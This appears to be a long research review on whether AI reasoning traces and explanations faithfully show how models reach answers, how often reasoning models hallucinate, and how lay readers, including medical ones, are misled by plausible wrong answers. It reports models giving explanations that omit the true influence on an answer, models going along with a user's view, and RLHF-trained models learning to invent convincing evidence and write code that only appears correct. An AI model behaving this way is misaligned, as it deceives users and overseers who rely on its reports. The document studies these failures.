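The last two rows cover post-hoc explanations, which a user gets by typing "why?" after an answer. The models rarely gave the extreme reason and usually offered a respectable one, such as variety across scientific fields.

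R1's rates may be too low. Hao and colleagues say they asked the follow-up question about all 30,000 lists, including many in which R1 had kept the obvious name and so had no omission to explain. Without those lists, its rate could be as high as 63% for plausible reasons, but still no more than 7% for extreme ones.

Explanations that leave things out can still be informative. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, questions such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other AI models then predicted the answer for a slightly different patient, with and without the first model's explanation. If *A* is the share of correct predictions, the benefit of the explanation is

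$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 79% achieves 9 of the 30 possible points of improvement, a gain of 30%. The actual gains ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, and the researchers reached the same conclusion when they used reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that had given the same answer, so they seem to contain something specific to that model.

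But between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that all five predicting models got the answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve.

### Traces are more faithful when the task needs them

Whether the displayed reasoning shows how the answer was reached seems to depend heavily on the difficulty of the question. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) read the internal activity of R1 and gpt-oss-120b as the models reasoned. On easy questions that mainly required recall, this activity revealed the final answer long before the trace did, but the models kept writing as if they were still deciding. On hard science questions with several steps, the written reasoning was genuine. Stopping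 the models once their internal activity showed a confident answer cut up to 80% of the text on the easier set and 30% on the harder one, with similar accuracy.

Visible changes of mind, such as backtracking, occurred almost only in responses where the model's internal activity also shifted substantially. A reader who sees a model hesitate is therefore probably seeing real uncertainty, but this doesn't show that hesitant answers are wrong more often.

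In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) restarted a model 50 times from each point in a reasoning trace and measured the share of runs that reached the same final answer. They counted a step as consequential if it clearly changed that share by more than 10 percentage points. Nearly every response to the hardest mathematics problems contained at least one such step, but fewer responses to easy problems did.

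When a small reasoning model judged people's behavior in everyday moral conflicts, 58% of its responses contained a consequential step. Adding a suggested verdict reduced that share to 15%. Hint tests may therefore make reasoning traces look less faithful than they are in ordinary use, because the hint gives the model an answer it would otherwise have had to work out.

A step can also be necessary without being consequential in this sense. If a model always adds up a bill correctly, restarting it just before the addition will give the same total every time. The addition doesn't change the odds of getting that total, but the model may still have needed to do it.

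Many questions from patients and tenants, such as whether two common drugs interact, require recall more than the kind of reasoning used in competition mathematics. A long trace about such a question may contribute little to the answer. Such traces could become more common as models do more tasks without written reasoning. Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can do this way "is greatly expanded".

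### Can readers tell which steps mattered?

Even when a trace does affect the answer, people are bad at seeing how. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) showed 80 people traces from R1 and Qwen3-32B for school arithmetic problems. Each of the 50 questions highlighted a target sentence and four earlier ones. The researchers had removed each earlier sentence in turn and had the model regenerate the target. Removing one of the four changed the target, and participants had to identify that sentence.

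Participants were right 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. Nobody scored above 48%, and neither a scientific education nor experience with AI helped. On 25 of the questions, at least half the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right only 40% of the time. Participants scored 37.8% on R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen's.

People may still be able to follow the argument. In one problem, a man runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right choice of earlier sentence is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," although it would be natural to choose the one that restates the distance. The distance is still in the question, so the model doesn't need the restatement. The remark about breaking the problem down steers what the model writes next, but someone checking the arithmetic can safely ignore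 it.

The text may not contain enough information to identify the important steps. In a geometry trace, Du and colleagues found that a sentence about a possible error in the setup had no effect on the final answer, while a similar sentence about the coordinates of one point raised the chance of that answer from about 52% to 94%. They then asked AI models to find the consequential steps from the text alone. The best model without special training scored about a ninth of what the researchers estimated was achievable. Models trained for the task reached roughly half the achievable score when the final answer was wrong, but only 10% to 20% when it was right. Wrong answers may have been easier partly because the consequential step was often the one that stated the answer. The study did not test human readers, but they would have to work from the same text.

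People also find raw traces harder to follow than summaries or post-hoc explanations. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people, in four groups of 25, to rate different accounts of how a model had answered questions about the timing of events. On a scale of 1 to 5, people rated how easily they could follow each step at 3.46 for R1's raw trace, 4.54 for a summary and 4.28 for a post-hoc explanation. They rated mental demand at 4.65 for the trace, 2.87 for the summary and 2.92 for the explanation.

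The raw trace also got the lowest rating for helping people understand why the model reached its conclusion. The highest rating, 4.86, went to tidy solutions that an algorithm generated without R1, so they couldn't show how R1 reached its answer. Readers seem to judge whether an explanation makes sense, and they have no way to tell whether it reflects how the model reached its answer.

People may trust an unfaithful explanation as much as any other when they see it by itself. In *Why Would You Suggest That?* (Sharma, Siu and colleagues, 2024), 99 people imagined that they were reporters getting headline suggestions from an AI. Some suggestions came with explanations that the researchers had told the AI to make false. When people rated each response by itself, the type of explanation made no significant difference to their trust, but when they ranked responses side by side, they trusted the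 false explanations less.

People using a chatbot normally see one explanation at a time, so the ratings are closer to real use than the rankings. However, Sharma and colleagues didn't know the AI's real reasons for any headline. Participants who ranked the false explanations lower may have found them worse without detecting that they were unfaithful.

### What an unfaithful trace costs the reader

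In the anatomy example, if the model cites the professor's opinion in its trace and concludes that the vessel is the pulmonary artery, the trace is faithful but the answer is wrong. All the hints in Young's study pointed to wrong answers, so the roughly 7,000 traces in which a model acknowledged a hint were faithful on that point and still led to a mistake. Similarly, a trace may accurately show that the model relied on a particular court case, even though the case is fabricated.

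The opposite mismatch would occur if the model had first chosen the artery and the professor had favored the vein. The model might switch to the vein and explain that veins carry blood towards the heart. The answer and the argument would both be right, but the trace would be unfaithful because it didn't mention the professor. Young cites a study by Cornish and Rogers that found something similar in R1, which mentioned fewer than 2% of helpful hints to logic puzzles, compared with 94.6% of harmful ones.

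If readers can check the steps, it matters little whether the displayed reasoning shows how the model reached its answer. If they can't, an accurate account of the model's reasoning still doesn't help them much, because that reasoning can rest on a false fact.

The main cost comes when the missing influence would have been a reason for doubt, especially if the reader supplied it. Suppose a tenant thinks the notice period is one month rather than two, and hunches like this are right half the time. A chatbot that works out the answer independently is right 90% of the time. If it agrees with the tenant, the chance that they are both right is 90%. But if the chatbot simply repeats the tenant's view in a share *f* of cases, the chance falls to

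$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{agreement}) = \frac{f + 0.9\,(1 - f)}{1 + f}$$

If *f* is one half, the chatbot's agreement means the tenant has only a 63% chance of being right. If *f* is one, the chance is 50%, the same as with the hunch alone. These figures are invented, but the tenant can't know the real value of *f*. A faithful trace would show when the chatbot had just gone along with the tenant's view, but an unfaithful one gives reasons that seem independent, and the tenant may mistake them for a second opinion.

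## Do reasoning models write wrong answers that are harder to catch?

Many people who use a reasoning model read only its final answer. Reasoning could still mislead them if it led the model to make things up more often or made its remaining mistakes harder to recognize. Developers and independent testers have measured how often models make things up. There is weaker evidence on how hard the mistakes are to recognize, and much of it comes from AI raters.

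### How often reasoning models make things up

In 2025, OpenAI's newer reasoning models made things up more often than the one before them. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card*, published that April, gives results from two tests designed to elicit hallucinations. SimpleQA has about 4,000 short factual questions, and PersonQA has questions about people.

| | o1 (earlier model) | o3 | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
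| SimpleQA, right | 47% | 49% | 20% |
| SimpleQA, hallucinated | 44% | 51% | 79% |
| PersonQA, right | 47% | 59% | 36% |
| PersonQA, hallucinated | 16% | 33% | 48% |

OpenAI had expected o4-mini to do badly, because smaller models know less. It said o3 makes more claims overall, so it gets more right and more wrong. That seems to explain only part of o3's result. The accuracy and hallucination rates on PersonQA add up to 92% for o3 and 63% for o1, which suggests that o1 declined far more questions. But of the questions they answered, o3 got about 36% wrong and o1 about 25%, so o3 was also less reliable when it answered. All three are reasoning models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

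Models have improved a great deal since then. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an independent test from autumn 2026, measures what models can recall about subjects such as health, law and software engineering. A model's net score is the percentage of questions it gets right minus the percentage it gets wrong, and declining to answer doesn't change the score. When Artificial Analysis launched the test in November 2025, the best models scored only slightly above 0. The best score is now 54, even though the firm has removed questions that had become too easy.

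Which model looks best depends on whether the test penalizes guessing. Claude Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, at 68%, but it also got 22% of questions wrong, which gives it a net score of 46, behind Gemini 4 Carbon. Carbon's published figures work out at about 59% right and 5% wrong, and it declined or only partly answered more than a third of the questions. Someone who believed every full answer would be misled by 24% of Fable's and 7% of Carbon's.

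If a test counts only right answers, guessing can't lower a model's score. A model with a 30% chance of being right gains 0.3 of a point on average by guessing, so a developer who wants a high score has no reason to teach it to say "I don't know". On the net score, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, the same guess loses 0.4 of a point on average. Guessing raises the net score on average only when the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

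The right penalty depends on how much a mistake would harm the reader. With a penalty of half a point per wrong answer, Fable would score 57 and Carbon 56. With a penalty of five points, which might be reasonable for questions about drug doses, Fable would score −42 and Carbon 36.

Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate" that is easy to misread. Of the questions a model didn't answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of declining. Fable's rate is about 69%, although only 24% of its full answers are wrong. A model that knows little can also get a low rate by declining most of the questions it can't answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, 4%, but its net score implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On an earlier version of the test, the lowest rate was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model running without reasoning.

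These questions are harder than most of what people ask a chatbot. OpenAI has also tested its models on prompts meant to resemble real ChatGPT conversations, using another AI model to grade the responses. According to Aigazine, a news site, GPT-5.2 Thinking got 0.8% of its claims wrong, but 5.8% of its responses had at least one major error. The second figure is higher because a response can make many claims. The share of responses with a major error was 7.3% for GPT-5 Thinking and 8.8% for GPT-5.1 Thinking, so a newer model isn't always more accurate. These averages don't separate invented citations from wrong dates.

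Web search should reduce errors about facts that a model can look up. None of these figures compares the same model with and without search, so they don't show by how much.

### Scoring how well a justification exposes a mistake

A model that rarely makes mistakes could still be risky if its users can't spot them. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) proposed a score for error verifiability, which is how well a justification helps users spot mistakes.

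Raters first judge an answer by itself. Those judgments divide the answers into four groups: wrong answers that the raters accepted or rejected, and right answers that they accepted or rejected. Raters then judge the answers again with the justification that the model wrote for its user. Each group gets a score between 0 and 1, the share of its answers that the raters judge correctly this time, and the overall score is the average of the four:

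$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\,\big(v_{\text{FP}} + v_{\text{TN}} + v_{\text{FN}} + v_{\text{TP}}\big)$$

The subscripts stand for false positive (a wrong answer that raters accepted), true negative (a wrong answer they rejected), false negative (a right answer they rejected) and true positive (a right answer they accepted).

Weighting the four groups equally prevents a rater who accepts every answer from scoring well. If a model is right 90% of the time, that rater's judgments are 90% accurate, but they score 0 for both groups of wrong answers and 1 for both groups of right ones. The average is (0 + 0 + 1 + 1) / 4 = 0.5, the same as for random guessing.

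Zhu and colleagues used the score to track a small downloadable model, Tulu 3.1-8B, during training. The table shows results for grade-school math problems before and after preference training, which pushes a model towards the preferred response in each of many pairs. It also includes the finished model, which had some further training.

| Share judged correctly with the justification | Before preference training | After preference training | Finished model |
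|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted at first (FP) | 0.717 | 0.602 | 0.656 |
| Wrong answers rejected at first (TN) | 0.872 | 0.824 | 0.830 |
| Right answers rejected at first (FN) | 0.872 | 0.889 | 0.897 |
| Right answers accepted at first (TP) | 0.955 | 0.977 | 0.974 |
| Average of the four | 0.854 | 0.823 | 0.839 |
| Model's own accuracy | 65.9% | 82.2% | 88.2% |

The first row matters most because it covers wrong answers that only the justification could expose. The justification led raters to change their minds about 72% of these answers before preference training and 60% afterwards. Zhu and colleagues suggest that preference training makes every response more fluent, which removes signs that could otherwise help raters spot a wrong answer.

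They may be right, but the model also got better at math during this training, and its share of wrong answers fell by about half. If it mainly stopped making obvious mistakes, the remaining ones would be harder to catch even if its writing hadn't changed.

The fall is also no larger than the variation between the paper's own measurements. In three parts of the study, the finished model scores 0.656, 0.506 and 0.424 for the same group of answers on the same set of problems. The fall also doesn't appear on every kind of question. Zhu and colleagues followed two models on four sets of questions. Between the start of preference training and the finished model, the score for this group fell in all four comparisons on mathematics and rose in all four on factual knowledge, though two of the eight differences were tiny.

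### More accurate models, fewer visible mistakes

Zhu and colleagues also compared seven finished models, and the more accurate ones tended to have lower verifiability scores. On the grade-school problems, Llama 3.1-8B got 77.9% right, and its justifications exposed 60% of the wrong answers that had fooled raters at first. DeepSeek-V3 got 95.9% right, but its justifications exposed only 7%. One exception was Llama 4 Maverick on competition mathematics, where it got 90.3% right and had the highest verifiability score of the seven models.

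The more accurate model may still be safer to use. In 100 grade-school problems, Llama 3.1-8B makes about 22 mistakes, and the raters accept between 24% and 40% of them, depending on the group, which is roughly 5 to 9 wrong answers. DeepSeek-V3 makes only about 4 mistakes, and the raters accept 3 or 4 of them. A user who checks every answer would therefore accept fewer wrong answers from DeepSeek-V3, but would be less likely to notice any particular mistake.

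The comparison between models has the same weakness as the one between stages of training. When a strong model gets a grade-school problem wrong, the problem is probably confusing, or the answer key may be wrong. A weak model also fails on easy problems, where a rater is more likely to spot the error. Researchers would need to compare the models' mistakes on the same problems to find out whether strong models write more convincing justifications.

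### Are AI raters a good substitute for people?

The raters in all these comparisons were three AI models: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Zhu and colleagues compared the models' judgments with those of 19 university students, who judged answers to competition-level math problems. Each student saw eight answers alone and eight others with justifications, and had about three minutes for each, without paper or a calculator.

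The students judged 83.6% of the answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. Each percentage comes from about 150 judgments, so a rough 95% interval for the difference runs from a fall of 11 points to a rise of 6, and the justifications may have had no effect. The students were also not typical non-experts, since they had passed a math test to take part and could usually judge the bare answer correctly. For people who can't do that, a justification could help more, and perhaps also mislead more.

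The AI raters agreed moderately well with the students. Agreement was 0.48 for bare answers and 0.50 for answers with justifications, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But the students judged only math, so we can't tell from their results whether AI raters react as people do to an explanation of a historical or medical fact.

AI raters can also be easy to persuade. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 14 AI models to judge proposed answers to questions about pictures, including medical scans and charts. On average, the models rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when they saw no explanation, 29.7% when they saw an ordinary explanation written after the answer, and 28.6% when they saw reasoning written alongside the answer. They also rejected fewer right answers when they saw explanations,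 so the explanations mainly made them more willing to accept answers, right or wrong, as Kim and colleagues found with people. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no more effect than plain explanations.

The effect varied a lot between AI judges. Two of the 14, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they were given an explanation. With raters like these, Zhu and colleagues might have found the more accurate models' mistakes less convincing.

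### Rewriting the justification

Zhu and colleagues then tried to make mistakes easier to catch by rewriting the justification and leaving the answer alone. Changing the style didn't reliably help. Numbered steps, a more professional tone and simpler language each made verifiability worse on grade-school math for all three models they tested. Verifiability fell most for wrong answers that had fooled raters at first. This could matter for reasoning models, whose final answers often present a tidy version of a messy trace, although Zhu and colleagues were rewriting ordinary answers.

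Making answers sound less certain also did little. The models' confidence estimates weren't good enough to make answers sound unsure only when they were likely to be wrong. Rewriting every answer to sound unsure worked about as well as rewriting only the least confident ones, and the improvement was usually under 0.02. Picking the longest of five candidate answers had no consistent effect, which is further evidence that length alone doesn't make a justification hard to check.

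Two methods did help, and both added new information. For mathematics, the rewriting model compared the answer with several other attempts at the same problem and marked the steps where they disagreed as doubtful in the new justification. If one attempt multiplies by 12 where the others multiply by 10, for example, the reader knows to check that step. This raised the overall score for all three models on both sets of math problems, by 0.024 to 0.083. Most of the improvement came from wrong answers.

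Comparing attempts didn't reliably help with factual questions. When attempts at a math problem disagree, the disagreement usually points to a particular calculation, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it in every attempt. On a set of questions chosen because models tend to answer them confidently but incorrectly, comparing attempts reduced Tulu's score by 0.069.

For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked each claim in the justification. The rewriting model then added a visible note beside any claim Claude labeled false or unverifiable. Scores rose by 0.026 to 0.086. On questions of academic knowledge, Llama 3.1-8B's justifications exposed 51% of initially accepted wrong answers, up from 29%.

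The fact-checker that Zhu and colleagues call an "oracle" is another language model and can be wrong. If a product has access to a stronger model, that model could answer the question in the first place. The checker is more useful when it has something the original model lacked, such as a medical database. Both methods also work only after the model has answered. Developers could instead train models to write answers that are easier to check.

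### Training on human approval

The best evidence that training can make mistakes more convincing to people comes from older models. Developers often have people rate some answers, train a separate model (the reward model) to predict those ratings, and then train the language model to write answers that the reward model rates highly. If the people can't tell a right answer from a plausible wrong one, this process may reward plausibility.

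In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One answered questions about long stories, choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer and could consult the story. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it.

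| Task, and what the training rewarded | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, predicted ratings of arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly changed how often the models were right. Wen and colleagues also calculated these rates only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The increases therefore can't be due to the model no longer making easy mistakes, though that change could explain the results of Zhu and colleagues.

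The model that answered questions about stories invented evidence both before and after training, but its later inventions were more convincing. Before training, its made-up evidence was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. After training, it quoted economic statistics that weren't in the text in an argument about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. Its arguments also became more consistent, whereas before training it had sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

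The trained programming model wrote faulty programs that passed all the tests the students thought of, usually three to five. Its code was also harder to follow, so the students relied more on those tests. They spent slightly longer on its programs and still made more mistakes.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later found serious problems in the experiment's code. As they explain in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, the training code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, although the stories averaged about 5,000. In 86% to 88% of cases, the remaining text wasn't enough to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. The model being trained therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score an argument only on whether it sounded good.

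In a critique published in 2026, Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the three experiments. They gave both models the full story, used a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, but had stayed around 50% in the original experiment. When they cut the stories short again, the newer model's accuracy stayed close to chance. Wen, the original paper's first author, told them that the reward model lacked the story because human judges in earlier work had also lacked full access to it. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help in deciding what was true.

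They didn't repeat the part of the experiment with people, so the increases in the table still measure how people responded to those models. But they probably exaggerate what normal training does, because a model without access to the evidence can learn little except how to sound right. Programming is a less clear case, because training cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the dense code that confused the students.

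Wen and colleagues' own comparison also supports this. Models they rewarded for being correct gave more right answers, and people accepted their wrong answers far less often than wrong answers from models that had learned to win approval. This is somewhat reassuring about reasoning models, because developers train them largely on math and programming problems that a computer can mark. Advice about a lease or a medicine is harder to mark automatically, so human or AI approval probably matters more there.

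### Comparing reasoning and ordinary models with the trace hidden

Zhu and colleagues showed raters only what a user would see, without any hidden reasoning, so their results allow a rough comparison between a reasoning model, Grok-4, and two strong models that answer without a reasoning trace, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 Maverick. The table shows how often raters caught wrong answers after reading the justification, with equal weight given to the answers they had first accepted and the answers they had first rejected.

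| Questions | Grok-4 (reasoning) | DeepSeek-V3 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school math | 29% | 17% | 33% |
| Competition math | 62% | 15% | 80% |
| Academic knowledge | 14% | 16% | 26% |
| Academic knowledge, harder | 29% | 28% | 37% |
| Common misconceptions | 18% | 25% | 36% |

Grok-4's mistakes were the hardest to catch on two sets of questions and fell between the other two models' on three. If hidden reasoning had a large effect of its own, they should have been the hardest on every set. The gap between the two ordinary models was often larger than the gap between either of them and Grok-4, so other differences in how companies build their models may matter more than reasoning does.

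Some of these figures may also be wrong because of how Zhu and colleagues marked the answers. On the three sets of factual questions, a simple program searched each answer for the letter of the chosen option and marked the answer wrong if it couldn't find one. A right answer in an unexpected format would therefore count as wrong, and a rater who accepted it would count as fooled. This is a real possibility because Grok-4's accuracy on the easier academic questions was only 71.6%, well below DeepSeek-V3's 83.3%.

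People did not judge final answers from both a reasoning model and an ordinary one in the studies by Zhu and colleagues or Wen and colleagues, or in the experiments on visible reasoning. The most direct test would show people only the final text from both models, using some questions on which the models reach the same wrong answer and others that both get right. Any difference in how often people accepted the two models' answers would then have to come from how the models write.

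To rule out other differences between models, researchers could instead use a single model and turn its reasoning on and off. But both sets of answers would then come from a model already trained to reason. If that training had permanently changed the model's style, its answers might be equally convincing with reasoning on or off, and the experiment would miss the effect.

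## What happens when the wrong answer is medical advice?

People can be good at rejecting wrong medical advice when the mistake is crude. *But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) found that 115 people trusted a chatbot's inaccurate advice much less than its accurate advice. Subtler mistakes are harder to catch, and an explanation can make them more convincing. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found that lay people followed an AI's wrong diagnoses more often when the diagnoses came with a written explanation.

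The experiment by Xu and colleagues is the medical study most directly relevant to reasoning, but its text was a post-hoc explanation, not a reasoning trace. The other studies of lay people mostly measure responses to wrong answers or to AI advice in general, so they don't show whether reasoning makes those responses better or worse.

### Crude mistakes and plausible ones

Denecke and Gabarron recruited participants online, mostly in Germany, the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Each person read 15 short chatbot answers, three for each of five complaints. For each complaint, two answers were accurate and one wasn't. The table shows how many people agreed that the advice was accurate.

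| Complaint | Accurate answers accepted | Inaccurate answer accepted | Wording of the inaccurate answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headache with disturbed vision | 74.8% | 35.7% | Tentative |
| Chest pain | 83.0% | 27.0% | Tentative |
| Rash | 75.7% | 21.7% | Confident |
| Child with a high fever | 68.3% | 17.4% | Confident |
| Heartburn | 74.3% | 11.3% | Confident |

Overall, people accepted 75% of the accurate answers and 23% of the inaccurate ones. That gives a *d′* of about 1.4, compared with 0.16 for the answer-only group in the experiment by Palod and colleagues. People also trusted inaccurate advice less than accurate advice, by about 2 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

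These results probably overstate how well people spot errors. Denecke and Gabarron had an AI write the answers and told it to make some of them inaccurate, so the mistakes may have been cruder than a chatbot's ordinary ones. Everyone also saw the answers in the same order. If that order followed the answers' numbering, each inaccurate answer came right after an accurate one about the same complaint, which gave participants a comparison that a patient with a single chatbot reply doesn't have. The researchers also judged the answers' accuracy themselves, without consulting a clinician.

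Denecke and Gabarron suggest that people catch bad advice more easily when a symptom is well known to be dangerous, such as chest pain. Their figures don't fit this very well, because more people accepted the bad advice about chest pain than the bad advice about heartburn or a rash.

The chatbot's tone had little effect on how confident people thought it sounded. Among accurate answers, confident wording averaged 5.4 out of 7 and tentative wording 5.3. Accuracy made a bigger difference, with accurate answers averaging 5.4 and inaccurate ones 4.0. People may think an answer sounds confident when they already believe it. The two kinds of wording may also have hardly differed, since the researchers didn't check whether people could tell them apart.

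The study provides even less evidence about disclaimers, because only one of the inaccurate answers had one. After reading that answer, 88.7% of people said they would seek a second opinion, almost the same as the 87.8% who said so after the inaccurate chest pain answer, which had no disclaimer.

An earlier study in *NEJM AI*, *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), seems to contradict all this. The researchers asked 300 people without medical expertise to rate answers to medical questions. Doctors had written some of the answers and a language model had written the rest. Physicians then sorted the model's answers into high and low accuracy. Participants found the low-accuracy answers about as valid and trustworthy as the doctors' answers, and were about as willing to follow them.

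One likely reason for the difference is that the mistakes were less obvious. The low-accuracy answers in this study were failed attempts to answer the question, and people had no accurate answer to the same question to compare them with.

The two studies also made different comparisons. Denecke and Gabarron compared a chatbot's bad advice with its good advice. The most striking result from Shekar and colleagues comes from comparing an AI's bad advice with doctors' answers, and people may mark a doctor down for being brief. Participants rated the AI's high-accuracy answers above the doctors' answers, so they may have noticed some difference in quality between the AI's better and worse answers, but they still didn't trust the worse ones less than the doctors' answers.

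Ding and Wang (2026), in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship*, surveyed 546 people in China who had asked an AI about symptoms. Those who thought more highly of the AI's explanations also reported that it helped them judge their symptoms more sensibly. These self-reports don't settle how well people use medical AI, because someone who had believed a wrong diagnosis could easily report the same benefit.

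### A headache and a case of heartburn

In Denecke and Gabarron's study, the inaccurate answer that fooled the most people was about a headache with disturbed vision: "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration. Try resting and drinking more water." The one that fooled the fewest was about heartburn: "That's nothing to worry about—just ignore it. Heartburn is never dangerous."

A reader can doubt the heartburn answer without medical training. "Never" is a very strong claim, and many people have heard that a heart attack can feel like heartburn. Ignoring the problem also gives an uncomfortable person no relief. The answer ends with a disclaimer that it doesn't replace a professional opinion, which seems inconsistent with such a definite claim.

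The headache answer has no sentence like that. Eye strain and dehydration can both cause headaches, rest and water are unlikely to do harm, and "probably" leaves room for other causes. It is bad advice because it doesn't mention that a headache with disturbed vision, though often a migraine, can also be a sign of a stroke or another emergency, and it doesn't say when to get help.

A careful lay reader could notice that the chatbot asked no questions, such as whether the headache came on suddenly, and gave no warning signs to watch for. But they couldn't tell from the text whether these omissions mattered. Park and colleagues' readers often missed this kind of omission.

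Reasoning might have helped or hurt here, depending on what it contained. If a trace had included migraine and stroke as possible causes before settling on eye strain, readers would have learned that there was something more serious to rule out. A post-hoc explanation might have said that long hours at a screen tire the eyes, which is true and would make the answer more convincing without hinting at a more serious cause. Denecke and Gabarron didn't test either kind of text.

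### When good advice sounds wrong

People who lack the knowledge to judge medical advice can still compare it with common sense. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, tested how much this comparison matters in a preregistered experiment with 1,502 American adults. Participants read advice attributed to a human nurse, an "AI nurse" trained for health care, or ChatGPT.

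In one scenario, a person had chest discomfort. Some participants read advice to seek emergency care at once, while others read advice to treat acid reflux, because other details made a heart attack unlikely. The reflux advice was less intuitive, but the researchers had written it to be accurate.

People found advice more credible when it came from the human nurse than from either AI. They also found intuitive advice more credible than counterintuitive advice, and this effect was about as large as the effect of the source, and sometimes larger. The difference between intuitive and counterintuitive advice was larger for chest pain than for a low-risk question about diet and cholesterol.

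Because Landrum and colleagues didn't include wrong advice, their experiment can't show how often people accept it. It does suggest another reason why Denecke and Gabarron's participants did so well. Someone who distrusts any answer that plays down a symptom would reject the bad advice about heartburn and the headache, but would also doubt the sound advice about acid reflux. That distrust wouldn't protect them from an AI that invented a reason to worry.

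Landrum and colleagues also found that people who were more skeptical of medicine thought the AI nurse was more competent and the human nurse less so. Earlier research they cite links this skepticism to delaying doctor's visits and having no regular doctor. Some of the people most inclined to believe a medical AI may therefore be the least likely to see a doctor who could catch its mistakes.

### Adding an explanation to a diagnosis

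Xu and colleagues asked 623 people without medical backgrounds to judge whether photos of skin showed a harmless mole or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. Participants first learned the standard warning signs, such as an uneven shape or border. They then judged 12 photos, both with and without help from an AI that was wrong about two of them.

One group saw only the AI's diagnosis and how confident it was. The other groups got a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, a set of similar photos, or a written explanation. A specialized image model made every diagnosis. GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can interpret pictures, then received the diagnosis and wrote an explanation for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

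| What people saw | Change in accuracy when the AI was right | Change in accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| Heatmap | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
| Similar photos | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| Written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

There were only two possible answers, so a fall in accuracy when the AI was wrong is the same as a rise in acceptance of its wrong answers. Adding the explanation to the diagnosis raised acceptance of wrong answers by 6.5 points and of right answers by 4.8. The explanation seems mainly to have made people more likely to agree with the AI, as explanations did in the trivia experiment by Kim and colleagues.

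After adjusting for differences between participants, Xu and colleagues estimated that explanations made the fall 4.8 points larger. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 9.3 points, so the true effect could be very small.

People who got explanations still had the largest overall improvement, because the AI was usually right. Suppose 100 people each judge 12 photos. On these figures, adding the explanation gives them about 48 more correct judgments when the AI is right and 13 fewer when it is wrong. That is a net benefit if all mistakes are equally bad, but a net harm if each mistake the explanation causes does about four times as much harm as each one it prevents. This is quite possible with skin cancer, since a missed melanoma may be fatal, while a false alarm may only lead to a doctor's visit.

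One of the photos shows how an explanation can mislead people even when nothing in it is made up. The AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. Its explanation was that one half of the mole didn't match the other, a warning sign participants had just learned. They could see some unevenness in the photo, but they couldn't know that harmless moles can be uneven too. Checking the explanation would therefore have made them more confident in a wrong diagnosis.

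Xu and colleagues say that the AI's explanations rarely contained false clinical signs but often mentioned signs that were unclear or only partly present. In Fok and Weld's terms, participants could verify the description of the mole but not the diagnosis.

Poor explanations didn't put people off much either. Zewe reports in an MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint by Xu and colleagues has a narrower result. When the AI was right, people improved more with written explanations than with heatmaps or similar photos, and this advantage was clearer among explanations that dermatologists had rated as poor. This shows that people didn't need a good explanation to follow the AI, but it doesn't show that they preferred poor explanations.

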